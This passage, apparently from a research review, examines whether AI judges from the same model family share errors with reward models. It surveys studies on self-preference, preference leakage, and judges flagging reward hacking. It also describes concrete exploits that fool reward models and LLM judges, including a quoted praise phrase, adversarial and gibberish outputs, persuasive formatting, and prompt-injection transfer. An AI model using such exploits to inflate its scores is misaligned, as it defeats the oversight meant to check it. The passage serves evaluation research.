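Observed agreement is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, or 0.61. Model 1 gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and model 2 gives them 0.7 and 0.4, so both average 0.55. Expected agreement is therefore 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and values near 1 mean that they are almost interchangeable. The two models score above zero because both give A most of the probability on the second question, where A is wrong.

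Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the same leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully separate evidence, but the trend also appears in the Helm data. Today's models are far more accurate than those in either study, so if the trend has continued, a model from another developer is a less independent check now than it was then.

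### Kinship with the policy is a different problem

An evaluator can be related to the reward model, to the policy, or to both, and people often fail to distinguish these cases. An evaluator related to the reward model may repeat its mistakes. One related to the policy may overrate the policy's writing, regardless of how the reward model scores it. In a study that uses only Qwen models, the evaluator is related to both. If a developer instead trains a Llama policy against a Qwen reward model and checks the policy with a larger Llama, the evaluator is related only to the policy.

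Sharing a family with the policy also distorts results differently from sharing one with the reward model. If an evaluator always gives models from its own family an extra half point, the policy gets it both before and after training, so it cancels when the developer compares the two scores. Errors the evaluator shares with the reward model don't cancel, because training increases them. Favoritism toward the policy matters most when a developer compares policies from different families, or when training changes how closely the policy's text resembles the evaluator's own.

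The best-known evidence of favoritism concerns models judging themselves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then choose between their own summaries and other models'. If two models judging the same pairs showed no favoritism, their average confidence in their own summaries would add up to 1, for example 0.7 for GPT-4 and 0.3 for GPT-3.5. The actual totals were more than 1, so at least one judge in each pair favored itself. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though they acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

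*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference of capable models is legitimate, because their answers often are better. But when their own answer is the worse one, stronger models favor it more than weaker models do in the same situation. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this harmful self-preference.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) extends the question from single models to families. It compares the support each candidate gets from a related judge with the support the same candidate gets from unrelated judges, so that quality isn't mistaken for favoritism. In every family tested, candidates got more support from related judges. Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from others. Accounting for this difference removed 61 percent of the family effect, so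 much of the favoritism may be a preference for text that is more predictable to the judge.

The effect can also be negative. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison with three large judges and smaller models from their families. The Gemma judge favored the smaller Gemma model by 3.8 points and the Llama judge favored the smaller Llama model by 2.6, but the Qwen judge scored the smaller Qwen model 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

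### When a judge doesn't have the right answer

Judges can also overrate models from their own family because they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each provider's most accurate model to grade the other models. Such a judge marks a wrong answer correct whenever it made the same mistake. Each judge therefore inflated the scores of less accurate models, and some of the largest inflation went to models from its own provider. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

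Goel and colleagues found the same pattern when nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B). Every judge tended to mark more answers correct when the model it was grading was more similar to it, as measured by CAPA. The correlation averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after adjusting for the graded model's accuracy. Similar models benefited even when they came from another family, so excluding judges from the graded model's family doesn't fully remove the bias.

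### Preference leakage

Training can also make a policy related to its evaluator. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage. For the closest relationship, they measured a bias of 23.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to imitate the judge's answers. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on choices between pairs of responses, the bias was 5.2 percent. With only a few example answers in the prompt and no training, it was −2.7 percent.

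Of these studies, the DPO experiment comes closest to training a policy against its own evaluator, because the judge that graded each student had also made the choices the student learned from. The 5.2 percent bias is reassuringly small, but the students learned from a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning can keep searching for new ones that the judge overrates.

Preference leakage doesn't seem to depend on judges recognizing their own students' answers. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. But a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82 percent of the time, so the students had evidently picked up recognizable habits. To test which habits mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing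 their style cut the bias from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8 percent. The bias was also larger on subjective questions than on mathematical ones.

Leakage isn't universal either. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average bias was −0.1 percent with one student model and 1.7 percent with another.

### Do judges go easy on relatives that cheat?

Whether a judge overlooks cheating by its own family bears more directly on catching reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by giving seven AI agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each of 1,258 submitted solutions was a case of reward hacking. The agents included models from both judges' families.

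The Claude judge was more lenient overall, so Prasad and colleagues took the difference between the judges on agents from neither family as a baseline. They then checked whether that difference changed when one judge judged agents from its own family. Their published counts give these rates.

| Agents | Flagged by Claude judge | Flagged by GPT judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither family | 48.6% | 53.3% | −4.7 points |
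| Claude agents | 70.0% | 75.6% | −5.6 points |
| GPT agent | 48.9% | 51.1% | −2.2 points |

The difference between the judges, measured as the Claude judge's rate minus the GPT judge's, changed from the baseline by −0.8 points for Claude agents (95 percent interval −4.2 to 2.5) and by 2.5 points for the GPT agent (−0.1 to 4.9). The opposite signs mean that each judge was slightly more lenient toward its own family. Neither effect is statistically significant, and the intervals make leniency of more than about 5 points unlikely.

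This doesn't contradict the studies that found favoritism, because the judges had a different task. Prasad and colleagues showed them the submitted code and its score on the hidden data, so they could decide largely on evidence rather than taste. Li and colleagues' finding that bias is smallest on objective questions is consistent with this. A same-family judge may be fair when it has hard evidence of a hack and still overrate an essay by a model from its own family.

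The test also doesn't measure the effect of a judge coming from the same family as the reward model. The agents were trying to raise a test score, and neither judge had supplied their reward.

### Where do shared errors come from?

Models of one family usually share pretraining text, training methods and preference data. Kim and colleagues' "same company" variable combines all of these, so their regression can't show which one produces the shared errors.

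Some apparent errors are faults in the test. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions had a mistaken answer key or more than one correct option. Such cases are too rare to explain most of the overlap. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possible labeling errors, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by about 5 percent.

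Two models could also make the same mistake without any common training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, so agreement above the chance level isn't proof of a common origin. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions, which could reflect similar pretraining, common misconceptions or flawed questions. The sample of 46 questions was too small to determine which.

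Architecture appears to matter less than training. Goel and colleagues compared two 7B Falcon models, one a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) and the other a Mamba model (a different architecture), with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. The table gives the CAPA for each pairing.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
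| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons were the most alike despite their different designs, which suggests that their shared training data mattered more than design. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made every pair more similar. Afterward, the Falcon transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the other Falcon. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune their models on similar instruction data. That is plausible, but tuning can also make models more confident, which can raise CAPA even if their preferred answers stay the same.

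Two experiments changed the training directly. Li and colleagues varied which model wrote a student's training text and found that this usually affected which judge favored the student, so distillation can make models related even when their base models differ. Christian and colleagues traced the differences in values between their Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models back to the base models. The same differences already appeared in the probabilities the base models assigned to words, which is good evidence that they came from pretraining. But neither experiment measured how often two scorers make the same mistake.

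Undisclosed links may explain some of the overlap between models that are supposedly unrelated. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, compared with 97 percent for two Llama models publicly known to be related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the Google and Writer models, but such close agreement is hard to explain without some common origin. A developer who used one to check the other would have had only a nominally cross-family evaluator.

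## Do inputs that fool one model also fool its relatives?

A policy in training searches for outputs that its reward model overrates, so mistakes on ordinary questions are only indirect evidence of whether a sibling model would catch those outputs. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a model fail, studies this kind of search directly. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that wasn't used to create it. If a policy's exploit transfers from the reward model to a sibling, both models' scores rise, so the sibling's score doesn't reveal the exploit.

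Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers. In a 2014 paper, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. The altered image often fooled other classifiers too, even ones trained on different pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2019. Images contain faint patterns that mean nothing to people but predict the right label, so classifiers rely on them. To test this, they altered images until a classifier gave them a wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images with the wrong labels. It could recognize cats in normal photos, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns, so an alteration that exploits those patterns tends to fool all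 of them.

If this explanation also holds for reward models, shared training data could matter as much as shared weights. That would help explain why the T5 reward models, which were pretrained separately but trained on the same preference data, all learned to reward long summaries.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, tested whether a phrase that fools one language-model judge also fools others. They searched an English vocabulary for words that, when added to the end of any summary, most increased its score from FlanT5-XL, a 3B Google model. The search produced "outstandingly superexcellently outstandingly summable", which they then tried on three judges from other developers. The table gives the average score on a five-point scale and the average rank of a summary with the phrase among 16 summaries of the same article. Without the phrase, the average rank is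 8.5.

| Judge | Score without phrase | Score with phrase | Rank with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL (used in the search) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 9.5 |

The phrase fooled Llama 2 almost as well as it fooled FlanT5, but it slightly lowered the scores from the other two judges. On a second task, grading chat replies, phrases found by the same kind of search fooled nearly every judge. An exploit can therefore transfer between unrelated models, but the experiment included no other model from FlanT5's family, so it can't show whether transfer is more likely within a family.

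### Training a policy to split two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Their method, Adv-RM, gives the policy this reward:

if R₁ > T: reward = R₁ − λR₂

otherwise: reward = R₁ − C

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from a second reward model, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold T is the average R₁ of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that missing the threshold is always worse than passing it. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, so a low score from the second model counts far more than a high score from the first.

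For example, with λ = 10 and T = 0, a response that scores 3 on the first model and 1 on the second gets a reward of 3 − 10 = −7, while one that scores 1 on the first and −2 on the second gets 1 + 20 = 21. The policy therefore learns to write text that the first model rates above average and the second rates very low. Bukharin and colleagues kept a response only if it passed the threshold and its value of R₁ − λR₂ was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

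The first experiment used two reward models with the same Llama 3.1 8B base and the same training data in a different random order. A larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold evaluator. For each of the 128 test prompts, Adv-RM found a response that the first model rated above average and the gold evaluator rated far below the normal range.

The gap between the siblings also correlated strongly and negatively with the gold score on these responses (−0.70, compared with −0.05 on ordinary responses). Even siblings that differ only in data order evidently make many errors they don't share, and comparing them can reveal those errors clearly.

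But Adv-RM searches only for responses that one reward model overrates and the other doesn't. If both overrate a response, the policy gets little reward for it, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss such cases. When they weighted the two scores equally, the success rate on the training prompts fell from 93 to 16 percent. Normal training doesn't reward a policy for finding outputs that a sibling model scores low.

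They then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial response to an ordinary one but an outside judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts. For comparison, the last column shows the human judgments of policies trained normally against the same reward model, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

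| Reward model attacked | Second reward model | Success, by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B | Normal training, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | An in-house NVIDIA model | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model did so for long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model for text without punctuation. Responses from normal training were rarely this bad and were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

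The 24 percent from Llama 405B is the most interesting figure for a developer choosing an evaluator. On the other two reward models, Llama 405B noticed the bad responses at least as often as DeepSeek-R1 did, but on the one built from Llama, it missed most of the bad responses that people and DeepSeek-R1 caught. We would expect this if the two Llama models shared a weakness. However, this is only one case, and Llama 405B may be poor at noticing gibberish inside a long text, whichever model rewarded it.

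Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between the reward models. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. The Nemotron result is only limited evidence in favor of same-family evaluators, because the two models seem to have different bases. NVIDIA developed both, but their names indicate that the 70B model is based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 340B model on NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4.

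Part of the result also followed from the method. The attacks on the 340B model were rewarded for scoring badly on the 70B model, so they could hardly have fooled it. The only fair test was whether attacks on the 70B model also fooled the 340B model.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial responses to the preference data as rejected examples and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks, and policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

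### Gibberish that scores better than GPT-5

A search can also find high-scoring inputs that are not normal language at all. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a policy write responses, replaced every token (a word or piece of a word) according to a fixed random scheme, and scored the resulting gibberish with a Llama-based Skywork reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. They then trained the policy on the scores. By the end, the gibberish averaged 43.8 points, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged 17.5. All 800 test responses outscored the GPT-5 answer. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model did not give high scores to all gibberish.

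The method also worked on a Qwen-based reward model from the same series, where 93 percent of the gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's. In a variant of the attack on the Llama-based model, responses averaged above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens but only about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them to 1,792. An exploit that depends so much on exact length may be closely tied to one model's weights. But Zhang and colleagues attacked the two reward models separately and did not report how either scored the other's gibberish. That comparison would have been valuable because the models belong to the same series but have different bases.

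The clearest difference between families appears in models that carry out tasks, not in judges. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that text optimized to manipulate one Qwen model still worked about 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, but in most cases less than 2 percent of the time on models from other families.

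### Can a sibling pick up hidden traits?

Models can also become more alike when one trains on the other's output, sometimes in ways that aren't visible in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one such effect, subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this works as long as the teacher and student share a base model.

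The same paper describes a likely mechanism. Telling the teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding a particular list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. The vector would presumably have no particular meaning in a model with different weights, which would explain why a shared base model matters.

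*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's own trait can miss part of the effect. It is uncertain how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, but attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

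An evaluator might acquire the reward model's preferences if a developer trains it on the reward model's output, such as written critiques, and both models started from the same weights. This could happen even if the developer removed every visible trace of those preferences from the text.

Models of different sizes in the same series have different weights, so this risk should be much smaller for a 7B and a 72B Qwen model. That may be one reason the 72B model's weakness for empty answers did not carry over to the 7B verifier trained on its grades.

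Subliminal learning requires one model to train on the other's output, and the traits in these experiments were things like favorite animals, so it does not imply that sibling models share scoring errors by default. Using a different base model does not fully protect against shared errors either, because a student can also learn from the text's explicit content, as Liu and colleagues' distilled Qwen3 judges apparently did from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

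### Odd strings and persuasive writing

These results suggest that odd strings, which exploit details of one model's weights, should fool mostly that model's relatives, while persuasive writing and attractive formatting could fool any judge because they exploit preferences that many models share.

The evidence about persuasive writing is fairly strong. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write instructions for a second model, which then answered questions. The reward was the score that Cohere's Command R+ gave the answers. Three judges from other developers then scored answers written with and without the instructions. For comparison, Alazraki and colleagues added one of Raina and colleagues' praise phrases to the original answers. All scores are on a ten-point scale.

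| Scored by | Original answers | With optimized instructions | With praise phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.06 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 8.94 |
| People | 6.22 | 6.24 | Not tested |

The optimized instructions raised every judge's scores, but people saw almost no difference. Accuracy on math and reasoning questions, averaged over three answering models, fell slightly from 45.9 to 44.2 percent. The answers now had clear paragraphs with explanatory headers, much like those in Su's run, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect the layout alone may explain the higher scores. The outside judges' scores rose about half to three-quarters as much as Command R+'s, although the judges may use the scale differently.

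The praise phrase lowered the scores from all three outside judges. This fits the rule, but Raina and colleagues had optimized the phrase for FlanT5, and it barely worked on Command R+ either. Liu and colleagues trained policies against one judge, and the outputs those policies learned to produce also scored well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark scored by language-model judges.

Persuasive writing can fool a judge's sibling model almost as badly as the judge itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3-4B model answer grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed reasoning. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. Zhou then measured how often different judges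 accepted the wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

The increase was about 25 percentage points for both the 4B and 8B judges, and 20 for the 14B judge. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more wrong answers than before, but their increases were smaller. The accepted answers looked ordinary. They were clean and fairly short, with the wrong number at the end. Zhou argues that all judges without a reference answer share the weakness of measuring how plausible an answer looks.

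Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much less transfer. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on similar problems against Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes. The policies learned to write fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. Wang then tested a 3B Llama judge on the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges.

The measure is 0 if a judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The 1.5B Qwen judge scored above 0.96 on its own policies' answers. On the same answers, the Llama judge scored only 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. It scored somewhat higher, from 0.07 to 0.36, on answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges. Plain language therefore makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. Wang did not rescore the answers with other Qwen judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether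 those judges would have resisted them too.

The evidence about odd strings is weaker. Hofer and colleagues' result directly supports the rule, but not for judges. The Llama 405B figure in Bukharin and colleagues' table also fits the rule, because the judge that missed the gibberish exploit was a relative. None of these studies tested gibberish from a policy trained only to raise one reward model's score on another reward model with the same base.

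Some exploits don't fit the rule. "Thought process:" is plain English, but it fooled Llama 3 and the 72B Qwen2.5 judge, while the 7B Qwen2.5 judge usually rejected it.

Odd strings are easy to catch without a second judge. Alazraki and colleagues tested a filter that flags unlikely sequences of words, set to flag no more than about 5 percent of normal answers. It missed 4 percent of the answers with the praise phrase, and people who knew about the possible attacks spotted 97 percent of them. With the optimized instructions, the filter missed 90 percent, and people flagged 14 percent, hardly more than the 12 percent of untouched answers they flagged by mistake. If the rule holds, using an evaluator from another family helps most with exploits that a filter or a quick look at the outputs would catch anyway.

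## What does agreement between judges show?

Developers rarely attack an evaluator with optimized text before relying on it. They usually run an easier check, in which two judges grade the same answers and the developer reports how often the judges agree. But judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and the standard measures of agreement don't distinguish between these cases.

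Suppose two judges each accept or reject the same 100 answers.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 68 | 4 |
| Judge A rejects | 4 | 24 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same verdict from both judges, here 92 percent. Some agreement is expected by chance. Each judge accepts 72 percent of the answers, so two judges accepting at random at that rate would agree on 0.72² + 0.28² = 60 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, much as CAPA does, by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes nearly the same correction, but also works with more than two judges, missing grades and numerical scores. In this example, alpha and the ordinary correlation between the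 two sets of verdicts are also 0.80.

Now suppose a careful person checks the answers and finds that 50 are good and 50 are bad.

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 48 | 20 |
| Only one judge accepts | 2 | 6 |
| Both judges reject | 0 | 24 |

If the two judges are equally often wrong when they disagree, each is wrong on 24 answers, and on 20 of those the other is wrong too. Their error correlation is 0.78. If the person had instead found that every answer both judges accepted was good and every answer both rejected was bad, each judge would be wrong on only 4 answers, never the same ones, and the error correlation would be about zero. The first table, kappa, alpha and the correlation between the judges' verdicts would be the same in both cases. This is a small instance of what Afrin and Shihab proved about scores in general.

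### Nine judges against 100 people

Measuring shared error therefore requires a standard from outside the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labeled every item. Nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. The figures below come from the main dataset, MNLI, except where noted.

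The judges were individually wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on about 0.04 items in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51 in 1,000. Unanimous verdicts, which look the most confident, were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to the 2.18 independent votes mentioned earlier. The equivalent numbers of votes for the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48.

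Krippendorff's alpha for the same panel was 0.55, below the 0.667 that annotation researchers often treat as a minimum. So moderate agreement doesn't prove that the judges are independent either.

The panel included two same-family pairs, and neither stands out.

| Pair | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 |
| Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.564 |
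| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (same family) | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout (same family) | 0.435 |
| Average of the 34 cross-family pairs | 0.389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.161 |

On this task, GPT-4o mini would have been a better check on GPT-4o than Claude would, despite coming from the same family. The two OpenAI models had almost the same error rate, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's greater independence. But the result may not carry over to grading responses. When Kohli had the judges choose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the same-family pairs exceeded the others by 0.109 instead of 0.047. There were only two same-family pairs, so I wouldn't put much weight on either figure.

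Kohli also tried keeping only the most accurate judge from each family. These seven judges were worth 1.93 independent votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. The panel was less independent than average even though no two judges shared a family, apparently because the most accurate judges fail on the same items. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation between their errors, to 0.46.

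### Ambiguous items can look like shared errors

To measure how much accuracy the panel lost because its judges did not vote independently, Kohli compared it with a simulated panel whose judges did. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, measured how often each judge gave each label in each group, and then simulated the nine votes independently at those rates. The simulated majority was right 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for the real one.

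The weak point is the rule that the most common human label is right. Suppose 40 people label an item neutral, 38 say contradiction and 22 say implication. Nine judges who all answer "contradiction" all count as wrong, though it's hard to say what mistake they made. People were similarly divided on many of the 51 items. Thirty-six came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the people.

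Kohli's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. By the same formula, ten labels drawn at random from the 100 human answers count as only 5.8 independent votes. The draws are independent for any given item, so the shortfall comes entirely from some items being more ambiguous than others. It implies an error correlation of about 0.08, a fifth of the 0.39 found between models. On the third dataset, the same calculation gives 0.16, half of the models' 0.33. Ambiguity could account for more of the correlation between models if they, unlike randomly chosen people, tend to read an unclear item the same way.

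It doesn't account for everything, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, studied the same problem with 32 newer judges and the same three datasets. When they counted right and wrong answers, the panel was again worth about two votes (1.97, 2.23 and 2.00). They then compared the panel with the full spread of human labels, so that an item on which people split 60 to 40 no longer had a single right answer. The panel matched that spread as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human spread were, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. The three methods measure different things, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the gaps between their results. But anyone quoting an effective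 number of judges needs to say which kind of error it counts.

The third measure also depends on the number of human labels. With 5 labels per item instead of 100, it fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on MNLI, although the judges' answers hadn't changed. As in Afrin and Shihab's audit, mistakes in the reference looked like errors the judges shared.

A leaning that judges share on ambiguous items can be a problem for someone checking a trained policy, even if no judge is strictly wrong. Most questions about the quality of an essay or a piece of advice are ambiguous, and a policy can learn to write whatever the judges favor.

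### Why a panel can still beat a single judge

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They found that three small models from different companies (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) judged better together than GPT-4 did alone, at less than a seventh of the cost. The table shows each judge's kappa with human graders on three sets of factual questions.

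| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beats GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it barely beats its best member on two of them and loses to it on the third. Most of the gain came from replacing GPT-4, which was surprisingly weak at this task, and little from combining votes. Just telling GPT-4 in the prompt not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel. Kohli likewise found that the best single judge roughly tied the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two datasets. The two studies differ mainly in what they compare the panel with.

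A panel can have advantages even when its judges are far from independent. A developer usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and Haiku was the best member on two of Verga and colleagues' datasets but not on the third. Averaging also dilutes errors that only one member makes, such as a bias toward its own answers. When the task was to rank whole models, the panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with that of Chatbot Arena's users, compared with 0.88 for its best members.

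Choosing the right judges for a panel may matter more than adding more. Li, Yu and Li estimated that their 32 judges reached 94 to 96 percent of what an unlimited number of similar judges could achieve at matching the human spread. But they improved panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing at most two members. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the new panels were slightly more accurate and their errors were 25 to 56 percent more varied by the third measure. They chose the replacements using the same items they used to score the new panels, which inflates the improvement. Still, a developer looking for an evaluator whose mistakes differ from the reward model's probably shouldn't start with the most accurate judges.

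### Does agreement before training predict what happens during it?

All of these figures describe ordinary answers. A developer needs to know whether two scorers that agree before training will still agree after a policy has trained against one of them.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested something very close to this, and did it with siblings. They trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 8B model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold evaluator while the other nine served as reward models, which gave 90 pairings. "Accuracy" in this study is how often the reward model prefers the same response as the gold evaluator, so it is simply agreement between two siblings. For each pairing, they optimized a policy against the reward model and calculated

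share of gain kept = (gold gain from optimizing the reward model) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold evaluator)

Agreement before optimization had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO, so it was less predictive under the stronger form of optimization. Reward models with similar accuracy also led to quite different policies. If errors were Gaussian and independent of quality, accuracy would determine how much of a score's rise is real, but some pairings fell well off the curve this assumption implies.

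For PPO, agreement between judges was most informative when they compared the best responses with middling ones, whereas for best-of-n, comparisons of middling and poor responses were more informative. That makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further, so the scorers' opinions of very good responses matter more. Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two helped a little.

The design has the same limitation as Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the gold evaluator is always a sibling and any error inherited from Llama counts as quality. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 show how well agreement predicts a sibling's evaluation after optimization, which may be too favorable.

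Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, avoided this by using math problems, where the true score is whether the answer is correct. They optimized against 14 open reward models with best-of-n, up to 1,024 samples, and plotted the reward model's score and the true score against the square root of the KL divergence. Their measure of overoptimization is

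γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

A γ of zero means the reward model's curve matches the true one. If the reward model always showed twice the true gain, γ would be 1.

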